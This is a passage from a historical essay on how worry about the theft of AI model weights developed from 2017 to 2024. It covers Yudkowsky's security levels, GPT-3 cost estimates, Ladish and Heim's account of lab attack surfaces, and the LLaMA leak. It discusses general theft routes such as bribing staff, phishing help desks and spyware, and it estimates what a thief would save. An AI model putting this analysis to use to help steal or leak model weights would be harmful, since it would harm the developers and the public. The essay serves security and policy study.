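Whether publication helps an attacker depends, in their account, mainly on whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway and whether the attacker can use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight most helps strong researchers who had not quite reached it themselves. Code most helps weaker researchers, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights most help people who cannot afford the training run, and the number of such people depends on how much computation the model needs.

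Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about publication, but the same reasoning applies to theft. For GPT-2, the zone covered people who had one good computer but couldn't raise the roughly $100,000 needed to train the model themselves. They were mostly students, hobbyists and small-time spammers, who had little chance of breaking into a laboratory. Those who could have broken in could also afford to train their own model, so they didn't need the file. By this reasoning, rising training costs make theft more attractive and also widen the zone until, at some price, it includes criminal gangs and the intelligence services of smaller states, which know how to steal.

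Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected one of the most common arguments for publishing, that someone else will publish soon anyway. They thought researchers should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. Otherwise each group can use the others to justify publishing, and everyone publishes even if they would all have preferred to wait. Leahy had reached a similar view the previous summer. In GPT-2's case, though, the facts supported Gokaslan and Cohen, since by then OpenAI knew of more than five other groups that could have done what they did.

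Critics could fairly reply that defenders need the models too. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by saying that language models weren't dangerous. When his own team later released one in full, he said that they were dangerous, and that they should be open so researchers could learn to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe questioned how much this access would help defenders. Large companies such as Facebook had researchers who could build such models themselves, and attackers can practise against a public detector. The Grover team found that if they discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

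They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not consider the ordinary benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm, and they had no data on actual misuse to test their claim. GPT-2 gave them little support, since OpenAI reported almost no misuse of it.

### The view from 2024 and 2026

In May 2024 Karpathy published code that trained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The $20 covers only that version, which OpenAI released the day it announced GPT-2, though people sometimes quote it as the price of GPT-2 as a whole.

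A better comparison came in January 2026, when Karpathy trained a model that outscored the full 2019 GPT-2 on a combined measure of 22 tests. Training took three hours on one machine with eight Nvidia chips and cost about $73, a six-hundredth of the $43,000 he had calculated for the original. He noted that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that rate was steady, the cost of rebuilding GPT-2 would have halved in the nine months between OpenAI's announcement and the full release.

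Jack Clark, one of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement, revisited it five years later, when he was at Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalled a group of "wild-eyed technologists" who had made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. He still thought that harms forecast from a good understanding of the technology would arrive eventually. But he wrote that forecasters had a poor record of judging their timing, scale and severity (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

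Clark mostly applied this lesson to regulation. In *GPT2 five years on* (2024), he was uneasy about requiring licences to develop AI and about making large open models harder to release, because governments rarely give back powers. The only 2019 proposal he was still confident about was that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they spread.

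## 2017–2021: worry about theft that was shared but seldom published

OpenAI's updates on GPT-2 in May and August 2019 discussed other people rebuilding the model but not stealing it. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019), posted on 20 June, was partly about theft and predicted that states and other attackers would try to steal from the leading AI projects. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thanked some of OpenAI's staff for commenting on the post. They wrote it for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can with their money and careers.

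They called the worry "a common view" among people who had studied AGI strategy for several years, though those people disagreed about the details and which risks were largest. If that was true, more people worried about theft than the published literature suggests.

### Two harms from theft

Zabel and Muehlhauser warned that a malicious or careless group might steal the best technology in the world and be the first to deploy AGI. They also warned that theft might intensify races between projects, so that developers rush and leave too little time for safety research and testing.

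Adding a spy to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race model produces the second harm but not the first, because the teams differ only in capability and would all take the same precautions in the same position.

In a footnote, Zabel and Muehlhauser added that the prospect of theft could make a project less safe. A project far ahead of its rivals has time for long safety tests, but its leaders will be more willing to run them if they are confident that nobody will steal the system in the meantime. If the tests take a year and spies have a 3 per cent chance each month of copying the system, the chance of a theft during the tests is about 31 per cent. Leaders worried about theft might be tempted to cut the tests to three months, which lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. Security that cut the monthly chance to 0.5 per cent would allow the full year of tests at a risk of about 6 per cent.

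Bostrom had advised activists to plan mainly for scenarios in which states took little notice of AI, but Zabel and Muehlhauser planned for states that would send their best hackers. Theft is an obvious problem for anyone who expects that. They took no position on how fast takeoff would be or how easily a rival could replicate a system.

The 2019 post discussed theft of "AI-related intellectual property" and did not single out weights. The phrase covers code, training methods and data as well as trained models, and how much a thief saves depends heavily on which of these he takes. The vague wording did little harm to the post's advice that people learn security, since a good security officer protects every file on a network. But it limits the post as evidence. It shows that people feared theft, but they may not have foreseen that a single file of weights would come to hold most of the value.

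### How common the "common view" was

Zabel and Muehlhauser gave their own account of what their colleagues thought, not the results of a survey. They were also trying to recruit, which gave them a reason to describe the concern as mainstream, and they qualified the claim with "as far as we know". But staff at five other organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, had commented on the post, and one of them would presumably have objected to a plainly false claim about what they all believed.

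Few people seem to have written about theft after the post appeared, even if many shared the worry. The forum lists dozens of later posts and comments that link to the post. Judging by their titles, those from before 2022 were mostly about choosing a career, and none was mainly about protecting AI systems. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours was already considering research on the subject in June 2019, but did not publish its review of information security as a career until January 2023. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked for comments, published a fuller treatment with Lennart Heim in 2022.

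One reader commented that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month job as a security engineer at Google, due to start the following Tuesday.

### The search for one expert

Open Philanthropy started looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018. It wanted someone who could work out which precautions were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help its grantees adopt them, and build a field of similar experts. Sixteen months later, it had not found anyone.

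One reason was that experts were expensive. Candidates and senior people in the industry told the foundation that it was a "seller's market", in which talented experts could choose between jobs running large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. That was a lot for a small organisation. MIRI (2017) put its spending for 2017 at roughly $1.9 million, so one expert at $500,000 a year would have taken more than a quarter of its budget.

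Money is a weaker explanation for Open Philanthropy itself. A newsletter from MIRI (2017) that December announced a three-year grant of $3.75 million from the foundation, and a funder that can award such grants can presumably pay a large salary. Most of the other obstacles that Zabel and Muehlhauser described had little to do with money:

- The job would bring less prestige than one at a large technology company, and it didn't match a standard job title.
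- The foundation knew too little about security to judge the candidates.
- It was especially careful about hiring someone who would learn where its systems were vulnerable.
- Its grantees might feel obliged to work with whomever it hired, even if they had doubts about the person.

The second and third obstacles reinforced each other, because the foundation needed help from a security expert it already trusted to choose another. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people who cared about catastrophic risks would retrain in security and solve this problem.

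One commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. He thought many people could protect an ordinary set of rented servers for perhaps $200 an hour or more. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, and they hadn't met its needs. It wanted something closer to a security officer, who would work out what a hostile state might try, design partly custom defences and train staff to use them.

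Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks needed about 3 to 15 security specialists in 2019, mostly for AI. They thought the number would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75 if AGI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated. Growth from nine people, the middle of their range, to 25 in ten years is about 11 per cent a year. So even two people worried enough about theft to write about it publicly expected, as their central guess, that a very small profession would grow slowly.

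Researchers also wanted security experts for other work, enough that someone could have spent a career in the field without protecting files from spies. Some wanted help with cryptography that would let rival AI projects check one another's claims, for instance about how they used their computing power. Others wanted to study AI that automates hacking, and some thought a security professional's habits of mind would help in designing safe AI.

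Non-profit groups eventually received the kind of help Open Philanthropy wanted. Wavefront Security, a firm founded in 2023, sells security services at cost to organisations such as AI safety evaluators. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security Cybersecurity Services* records a grant of $206,464 to subsidise those services. In February 2024 the foundation recommended a much larger grant, $6.8 million, for software and analysis on the security risks of advanced technologies, according to its *Pattern Labs* (2024). By then far more people were worried about stolen AI systems, so these grants don't show whether the earlier shortage was of money or attention.

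### What Yudkowsky wanted to guard

In November 2017, no public document set out how secure an AGI project ought to be, but Yudkowsky wrote a private one, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. MIRI published it in May 2022.

His six requirements were trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep research secret, operational security, a commitment to the common good, enough resources to stay ahead, and a deep understanding of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He described several levels of performance for each, and called the lowest "token". The table gives his standards for operational security and the thieves who would probably still succeed at each level.

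| Level | Yudkowsky's standard | Who could probably still steal the system |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Strangers can't wander through the building | Any competent hacker or dishonest employee |
| Improving | Encryption, secrecy agreements, and enough care to stop someone's little brother | Professional criminals and intelligence agencies |
| Adequate | Staff screening like that for a government security clearance; the AGI runs in a guarded server room with no outside connection | A major government that makes an unusual effort or risks detection |
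| Excellent | Military-grade protection | Few outsiders, but whoever supplies the protection may take control |

His "adequate" level is a serious standard. Until 2017 almost nobody had suggested publicly that an AI laboratory should have one like it.

Yudkowsky did not mention weights. He referred to intellectual property, which he said included a running AGI, and elsewhere to code, architecture, ideas and lessons learned. The code that runs a modern model is short and fairly easy to rewrite, so a project that guarded only its code would leave most of the value unprotected. But he also wanted to protect any information that would let someone recreate the code within about a year. That clearly covers weights, since a thief who has them has little left to recreate, and it also covers a detailed enough paper. GPT-2's protection would have fallen short of this standard on the day OpenAI announced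 the model, because the published description helped two students build an equivalent in six months.

The year comes from his view that a project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could make the system safe enough for the one task he thought essential, stopping anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, someone with a copy could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately. He thought this was certain if the code leaked to the public. He thought it was extremely likely if the code leaked to several companies' spies or intelligence agencies, because at least one of them would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others.

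This argument for worrying about theft in the months before takeoff is missing from his side of the 2008 debate. He still expected the final step to be sudden, but he now thought that a careful project would have to wait before taking it, which would give a thief time. Belief in sudden takeoff therefore can't explain a lack of concern about theft in 2017, at least for the person most closely associated with the idea.

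He still considered ideas at least as important as the finished system. He guessed that if a careful project's main ideas and lessons leaked, others could build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labour. In a hypothetical case where the careful project had used 500 researcher-years, a rival would need 50, or six months' work for 100 people.

He was also less willing than Bostrom's readers might expect to leave security to a state. He doubted that a project could get military-grade protection without doing more harm than good, because the leaders of any body able to provide it would be hard to trust. He worried about a project's own board as well as spies, and wanted the technical leaders to be ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to give the system away.

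### Four and a half years in a drawer

MIRI's December 2017 fundraising appeal listed the same requirements. The list covered operational security in two words, "strong opsec". MIRI admitted that it had not written up much of its strategic thinking in any detail and promised to say more about the requirements later. In the same weeks, Yudkowsky was writing publicly about security, but not about spies. His dialogue "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia" was about applying the habits of security professionals to AI design.

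A reader later asked what had happened to the promised explanation. Some time after November 2018, MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive", that the staff had repeatedly failed to find wording they were comfortable publishing, and that they had a lot of other work. By then MIRI also no longer published its research by default.

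When Bensinger published the document in 2022, he gave much the same account in the comments under Yudkowsky's text. Some staff members had had it on their list of things to release for years but had never produced a revision they liked, so he proposed releasing the draft almost unedited. MIRI had also come to think that more candid discussion would help, and Yudkowsky and Soares had more time for it because they no longer saw a promising direction for their own research.

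Bensinger never said that the document would help a thief, and it probably wouldn't have. Its four levels of operational security take up little more than a hundred words, and most companies with a security department already knew everything in them. The rest of the text may have been more awkward to publish. Yudkowsky wrote that Elon Musk had "started an openness fad and an arms race", and he judged both DeepMind and OpenAI far from adequate. MIRI had told its donors that it was generally on good terms with the leading developers and hoped to share its findings with them. It may have held the draft back to protect those relationships, but this is a guess, because the only reason MIRI gave was sensitivity.

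Because of the delay, people outside MIRI's circle could not offer ordinary security advice on the document until it was public. One commenter then pointed out that it hardly explained how a project could teach its staff to keep secrets or test whether they did. Another replied that security clearances mainly filter out likely spies, and suggested testing staff by offering an employee a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another section, then seeing whether the colleague reports the attempt.

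### Practical reasons against theoretical ones

The field's small size doesn't fully explain why it published so little about theft. The same few people wrote about boxing, tripwires and the values of a superintelligence, so they must have ranked theft below those subjects. Yudkowsky gave a reason for such a ranking when he called the lack of deep thinking about alignment "the real killer", because nobody could write instructions for getting better at it. Security does have instructions, and thousands of professionals follow them. A researcher with limited time might sensibly leave theft to those professionals, expecting AI projects to hire them when needed. Open Philanthropy's search suggests that this plan was risky, since a small foundation with unusual needs couldn't recruit one.

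A stronger explanation is that no laboratory yet owned a system that a government badly wanted to steal. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote about attacks that would grow as AI improved, and their estimate of 3 to 15 people fits this explanation, which is close to the one that models were small and cheap. It doesn't fully excuse the delay, because a laboratory can't build good security in a month. People who expected theft to matter in ten years had reason to start early, and Open Philanthropy tried to.

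Reluctance to draw attention to a weakness seems to have mattered least. Zabel and Muehlhauser announced publicly that their foundation and some of its grantees had been unable to hire the security expert they needed, which is useful to an attacker. Discretion probably affected hiring more than writing. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted recruits who were comfortable doing confidential work for long periods, and someone who quietly secured a laboratory in 2018 would have left little evidence to cite.

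The five theoretical explanations fit these views unevenly. The single-project explanation fits Yudkowsky badly, since he hoped for one leading project and still wanted it to keep out major governments. The preference for ideas over files still applies, but it mostly explains what he wanted to protect. Easy replication appears as a common objection to secrecy. Yudkowsky complained that in a typical laboratory, whenever anyone proposed keeping a discovery secret, somebody would object that "someone else will probably publish a similar idea 6 months later".

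The practical explanations apply to people who already worried about theft. The evidence that such people existed starts in late 2017, and it isn't enough to assume that others worried earlier. When Hanson discussed leaks in 2008, Yudkowsky had an obvious opening to bring up spies but didn't. He did not seem to be worried about theft then, even privately.

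## 2020–2022: GPT-3 and the assumptions that gave way

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. It never published those weights. Until then, concerns about the theft of AI systems had mostly been about systems that nobody had built.

### Ability from scale

OpenAI had good reason to expect a bigger model to be a better one. In January, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported training Transformers of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion weights, and measuring each one's loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as the model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. For models with all the text and computation they could use, loss depended on the number of weights, *N*:

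loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

The formula gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. This means the smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10 per cent, and the larger one about 20 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because GPT-3 was trained on less text than the formula assumes. But when Brown and colleagues extended the trend to 100 times as much computation, they saw at most a slight departure from it.

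Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. These results gave a laboratory little reason to think the exact arrangement of its layers was a valuable secret. They don't refute Yudkowsky's emphasis on architecture, because they mostly compare variations on a single design.

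Scale was expensive, though. The corresponding formula for computation has an exponent of only 0.05, so cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times as much computation. Few could afford that much computation, although the formula was public.

Much of GPT-3's recipe was also public. Brown and colleagues reused GPT-2's design, changing only how some layers use earlier words. They listed the number and width of the layers, the main training settings and the proportions of web pages, books and Wikipedia in the training data. But outsiders could not easily produce the weights.

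Even OpenAI was reluctant to produce GPT-3's weights a second time, whereas Krizhevsky could have retrained AlexNet in a week. OpenAI's researchers had tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug left some in. They wrote that the cost of training made it infeasible to start again, so they checked the affected tests by hand.

The usual estimate of that cost comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million), and that the total was $49 million (range $15 million to $130 million) including experiments and failed attempts. Karpathy's figure for GPT-2's training run was $43,000, so the cost of a training run had risen roughly 280-fold in little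 more than a year.

### Selling access

OpenAI announced in June that customers could use GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service began with a free two-month private trial. In September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had supplied the chips for training it.

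OpenAI gave three main reasons for selling access rather than publishing the model, the first of which was that the income would help pay for its research. It also wanted to be able to adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses, which it could not do after publishing it. For this reason, a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* called an API "inherently safer" than an open release. OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

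In a later comment to the NTIA, an American government agency, OpenAI said it had faced the same decision with GPT-2, but GPT-3 was much more capable, and this time it chose the API.

None of these statements mentions theft, but both the income and the control depended on nobody copying the weights. The company had planned to keep GPT-2's weights secret only temporarily, but it needed to keep GPT-3's secret for as long as it sold access to the model. It also held them on machines that had to answer requests from the internet.

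### How long others took

DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3. In December 2020 it finished training Gopher, a larger language model that outperformed GPT-3 on most tests, but outsiders did not learn of it until a year later. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind delayed the paper by nine months, partly to keep others from getting a powerful model too soon. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. He attributed the difference to Google's lower interest in very large language models, since it had the machines and the engineers. The lags therefore make the work look harder than it was for a company of that size.

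By September 2022, Cottier had found 13 models of roughly GPT-3's scale, including GPT-3. Most were as closed as GPT-3, so anyone who wanted the weights of such a model had to wait for a smaller group of developers to release theirs.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Months after GPT-3 | Weights | Who could get the file | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 12 | 6 billion | Anyone | Much weaker |
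| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | Anyone | Weaker |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Researchers, on request | Slightly lower test scores |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | Anyone | Similar size, not clearly as good |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion | On request | Probably slightly better |

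EleutherAI is a volunteer collective whose founders include Connor Leahy, the Munich student who had tried to rebuild GPT-2. It set out to rebuild GPT-3 but got less than a third of the way there, measured by the computation it used. The volunteers spent almost none of their own money because CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent them the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B. Borrowed chips had been enough to remake GPT-2 but were not enough to remake GPT-3.

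Meta deliberately copied GPT-3's size and much of its method when it built OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of its estimate for GPT-3, mainly because newer chips did the same work for less. Eleven people did the core work in about 78 days, compared with 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3. On the 14 tests given to both models, OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent lower on average, which Cottier counted as a successful replication. After readers told him that people who used OPT found it much worse than GPT-3, he replied that he probably wouldn't call it a success if he were starting again.

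BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anybody could download. The AI company Hugging Face led BigScience, the open collaboration that built it, and French research agencies gave the project computing time worth an estimated $3.4 million. The two master's students at Brown had matched GPT-2 in six months, but in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, Cottier was still 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

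### What a thief would have saved

In June 2020, a capable laboratory could expect to need at least seven months to build a model as good as GPT-3, and about $49 million in computing if it had to repeat OpenAI's trial and error. In the GPT-2 example, the bribe was $330,000, a typical researcher's yearly pay, and the thief had the file within a month. Stealing GPT-3 on those terms would have saved about $48.7 million and at least six months. The cost of running the model is left out because it is the same whether or not the model is stolen.

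| Model and date | Lawful route | Theft | Saving in money | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, spring 2019 | $100,000, 6 months | $330,000, 1 month | −$230,000 | 5 months |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | $49 million, 7 months | $330,000, 1 month | $48.7 million | 6 months |
| GPT-3, April 2022 | $6 million, 2.6 months | $330,000, 1 month | $5.7 million | 1.6 months |
| GPT-3, August 2022, if BLOOM will do | Free, immediate | $330,000, 1 month | −$330,000 | −1 month |

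The conclusion for June 2020 does not depend on the exact figures. Even at the bottom of Cottier's range, the thief saves nearly $15 million. An employee might well want more than a year's pay to commit a crime, but a bribe of $10 million would still leave a saving of $39 million. The time saved is less certain, because DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. A laboratory without that preparation would have taken longer than seven months and gained more from stealing.

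After that the saving shrank quickly. The row for April 2022 uses Cottier's estimate of what OPT-175B cost Meta, including experiments. In March 2022 DeepMind had also published a better training method, which uses a smaller network and more text. Cottier calculated that a model trained this way would match GPT-3 with about 15 billion weights and a third of the computation. At two bytes a weight, the file would be 30 gigabytes instead of 350. A rival could train such a model more cheaply, but a thief could also run a stolen copy on far less equipment.

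By then, a thief who wanted the leading model would have targeted not GPT-3 but PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022 with 540 billion weights. Each new leading model was very valuable to a thief for a year or two, until someone published an equally capable one.

These sums apply to a thief who could have built the model. Most people couldn't, so the cost of running it mattered more to them. Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM could write 150 million words in a day for $240, compared with $4,000 for the same amount through OpenAI's API. A propaganda campaign that produced 1 per cent of the volume of Twitter for a year would need about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for wages. That is less than 1 per cent of what GPT-3 cost to develop. The campaign could not lawfully buy the service from OpenAI, which cut off customers who ran such campaigns.

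With GPT-3, Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" therefore widened beyond students and small-time spammers to any organisation with half a million dollars and a few good engineers, including some that know how to break into computers.

### The old assumptions in 2022

Of the five proposed reasons for the earlier neglect, the belief that models were small and cheap was the most clearly out of date. AlphaGo Zero had also been expensive, but GPT-3 was far more general. Brown and colleagues gave it dozens of different tasks without retraining it, usually by showing it between 10 and 100 examples and asking it to complete the next one. It guessed the last word of a passage correctly 86 per cent of the time, 18 points above the previous record. It answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia test correctly. On another test of factual questions it scored 30 per cent, while a much smaller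 model that Google researchers had trained specially for the test scored 37 per cent. Someone who stole GPT-3's weights would have had a model that was useful for many kinds of work, though often not the best one available for a particular task.

Only a few companies could still replicate a leading model easily. DeepMind took seven months to build a model like GPT-3, not much longer than the students had taken with GPT-2. Everyone else waited about two years. Rethink Priorities was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 came from a company that did AI research and had over $10 million, sometimes with help from a university or a state. Money could replace some of the skill. Cottier thought that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could build such a model with about $10 million for computing, but that only the top three to seven laboratories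 could do it with $2 million.

Whether ideas still mattered more than model files depended on the developer. DeepMind and Google already had enough computing power, data and engineers before GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. They learned this from OpenAI's papers, and he guessed that without those papers nobody else would have had the insight for another six months (his range was 1 to 18). Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. Cottier ranked algorithmic insights first, training data second and trained models third among the things developers should be careful about publishing.

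A detailed study of how GPT-3 spread, written two and a half years after the model appeared, still ranked ideas above weights. That ranking makes sense for someone worried about a race between the leading companies, because an idea speeds up the strongest competitors for years, but the weights matter more to everyone who can't afford the training run.

The single government project had not appeared. The 13 models came from companies and collaborations in the United States, Britain, South Korea, Israel, China and France. Governments paid for some of the computing, with France supporting BLOOM and a government-sponsored Chinese laboratory supporting Baidu. Cottier knew of no state laboratory that had built such a model alone, though he allowed that an intelligence agency might have done so in secret. This was good evidence about who was building large language models in 2022 but weak evidence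 about who would build AGI, since Bostrom had expected governments to take over only when success looked close. Meanwhile, private companies held the model weights without military protection.

The evidence against sudden takeoff was the weakest. Predictable gains from scale looked more like Hanson's many small steps than Yudkowsky's single leap, and OpenAI was selling a useful product long before anyone had an AGI. If progress stayed gradual, a stolen model would be useful for years. But a smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in ability. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, giving the model examples lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20 per cent and raised GPT-3's by 10 per cent. GPT-3 also didn't test Yudkowsky's argument, which was about systems that are good at designing AI systems. In 2022 people could look up the cost, generality and number of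 large models, but they still had to argue for gradual takeoff.

### A debate about access

In the first months after GPT-3's release, the people closest to it discussed who should be allowed to use it. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and several other universities met to discuss what large language models could do and what would follow if many people used them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting. Participants noted that OpenAI could restrict how people used GPT-3 more easily through the API than if it published the model. They asked who should get access and why, and how a large number of outsiders could search the model for possible misuse.

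They also discussed disinformation, bias and jobs. The summary doesn't discuss anyone stealing the model. The closest it comes is a research question about how to allocate access while balancing "security, replicability, and fairness", and it doesn't explain what security covers. Someone may have raised theft, since the summary is short and the participants spoke on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them. But it evidently wasn't a main topic, even though one participant thought GPT-3 was the first system about which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI".

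One likely reason is that participants thought developers might have only six to nine months before others reproduced their results. If so, a thief who needed a month would save five to eight months. The participants concluded that the leaders should use the time to set good norms for the field, much as OpenAI had hoped to do with GPT-2. The six-to-nine-month estimate was accurate for a rich competitor, since DeepMind finished Gopher two months later.

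Brown and colleagues had considered hostile states, but as users of language models. OpenAI watched online forums where people discuss fraud and malware, and found fewer experiments with language models than after GPT-2's announcement, and no successful uses. Professional analysts it consulted about state-backed groups saw no change in the groups' operations. They thought language models might not yet be worth a large investment, partly because the models were hard to steer. Groups that saw so little use for a language model would have had little reason to steal one.

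### Ladish, Heim and their readers

In May 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a follow-up to Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post. They could now cite a real model as a possible target, and wrote that states might wish to steal models like GPT-3 for propaganda and code-writing models for hacking. A state might also steal from AI companies to help its own industry, or because it had read the same arguments about AGI that had persuaded Ladish and Heim. They stressed that a state's beliefs mattered more than the facts, because a government would decide whether to send hackers based on how near it thought AGI was, even if it was wrong.

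They argued mainly that such a system is hard to guard. A large model has an enormous attack surface, the set of points where an attacker might get in. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors. Each presumably had a laptop and some access to the model, and any of those laptops could have had a malicious browser extension. The model also depended on cloud servers and on software written outside the company, including the Linux operating system, whose core alone has more than 20 million lines of code. An attacker could also trick a help desk into resetting a password. If each of the 31 had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 27 per cent.

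Ladish and Heim's examples ranged from expensive attacks to almost free ones. Governments had paid millions of dollars for Pegasus, spyware that can take over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers talked Twitter employees into giving up their credentials and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Another group, possibly also teenagers, had recently broken into Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. Ladish and Heim thought ordinary precautions could have stopped or greatly hindered the Twitter and Nvidia attacks, but that keeping out a determined state would take extraordinary effort. They thought AI laboratories should start on it early because security is hard to add later.

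Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site, raised several objections. One asked which secrets were worth keeping, since most AI research was public and people often reverse-engineered the rest quickly. He pointed out that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator, already had good open-source implementations. Ladish replied that publishing habits were slowly changing, and that GPT-2 had been a turning point. A stronger reply would have been that an open implementation is mostly code for training a model, not a trained model. The best GPT-3 counterpart that anyone could download that month was GPT-NeoX-20B, and researchers had to apply to Meta for OPT-175B. The objection was much stronger after BLOOM came out in July.

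Another reader thought that only a small share of the research that advances AI spread through espionage. This was probably true, and Cottier's study supports it by tracing GPT-3's spread to published papers, borrowed computing time and shared software. But researchers publish ideas and seldom publish their most expensive weights, so the objection is weak evidence about whether someone would steal the weights. The same reader added that obviously nobody should leak a misaligned AI.

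Several readers doubted that defence was possible. One thought a laboratory could keep out most attackers, but saw no way to stop the strongest states from at least taking its source code, so it would need treaties or deterrence. A reader who had worked at two large technology companies said real security would require a company to design and make its own hardware and software, and to prevent any employee from changing anything alone. He expected this to be so slow and costly that less careful projects would get ahead. Ladish said it was an open question whether defence was feasible. He thought it was worth testing, because many plans for safe AI would fail if nobody could secure AGI development.

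Two other comments were about incentives. One reader suggested that spying could sometimes reduce the danger, because a government that learns its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, spying increases the danger when it brings the runner-up closer to the leader. Both effects seem plausible, since a spy can bring home either news of a rival's progress or the system itself. Another reader wondered whether fear of theft explained why nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on training a model. Someone replied that film studios and software companies spend hundreds of millions on files that are easy to copy.

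In June 80,000 Hours devoted a podcast episode to Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic. Its introduction made the economic case for theft more directly than anything in the earlier debates. It said that a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train might be only a few gigabytes and run on an ordinary laptop. Some small models were that size and could run on a laptop, but the training costs were those of the largest models. GPT-3 would have fitted on a portable drive, but no laptop could have run it properly.

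Companies had started to hire security staff. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's grew from two part-time people to a few dozen in about two years. Research on theft developed more slowly. Cottier's study of how models spread left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far, though he suggested studying them later and urged the leading developers to spend more on security. He was still finalizing the study in December 2022, about three months before someone leaked the weights of Meta's next language model, LLaMA.

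## 2023–2026: weight theft becomes a central concern, and old doubts return

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most tests. At two bytes a weight, that version took up 26 gigabytes, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size. Within weeks hobbyists had compressed the smallest version enough to run on a laptop. A group at Stanford turned the same version into a usable chatbot for less than $600 by training it further on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

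The leak required no hacking, because Meta had already sent copies to outsiders, any of whom could pass one on. It is therefore poor evidence about how well laboratories resist spies. But Meta could not get the files back. RAND wrote a year later that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The arguable case was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

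### Promises and laws

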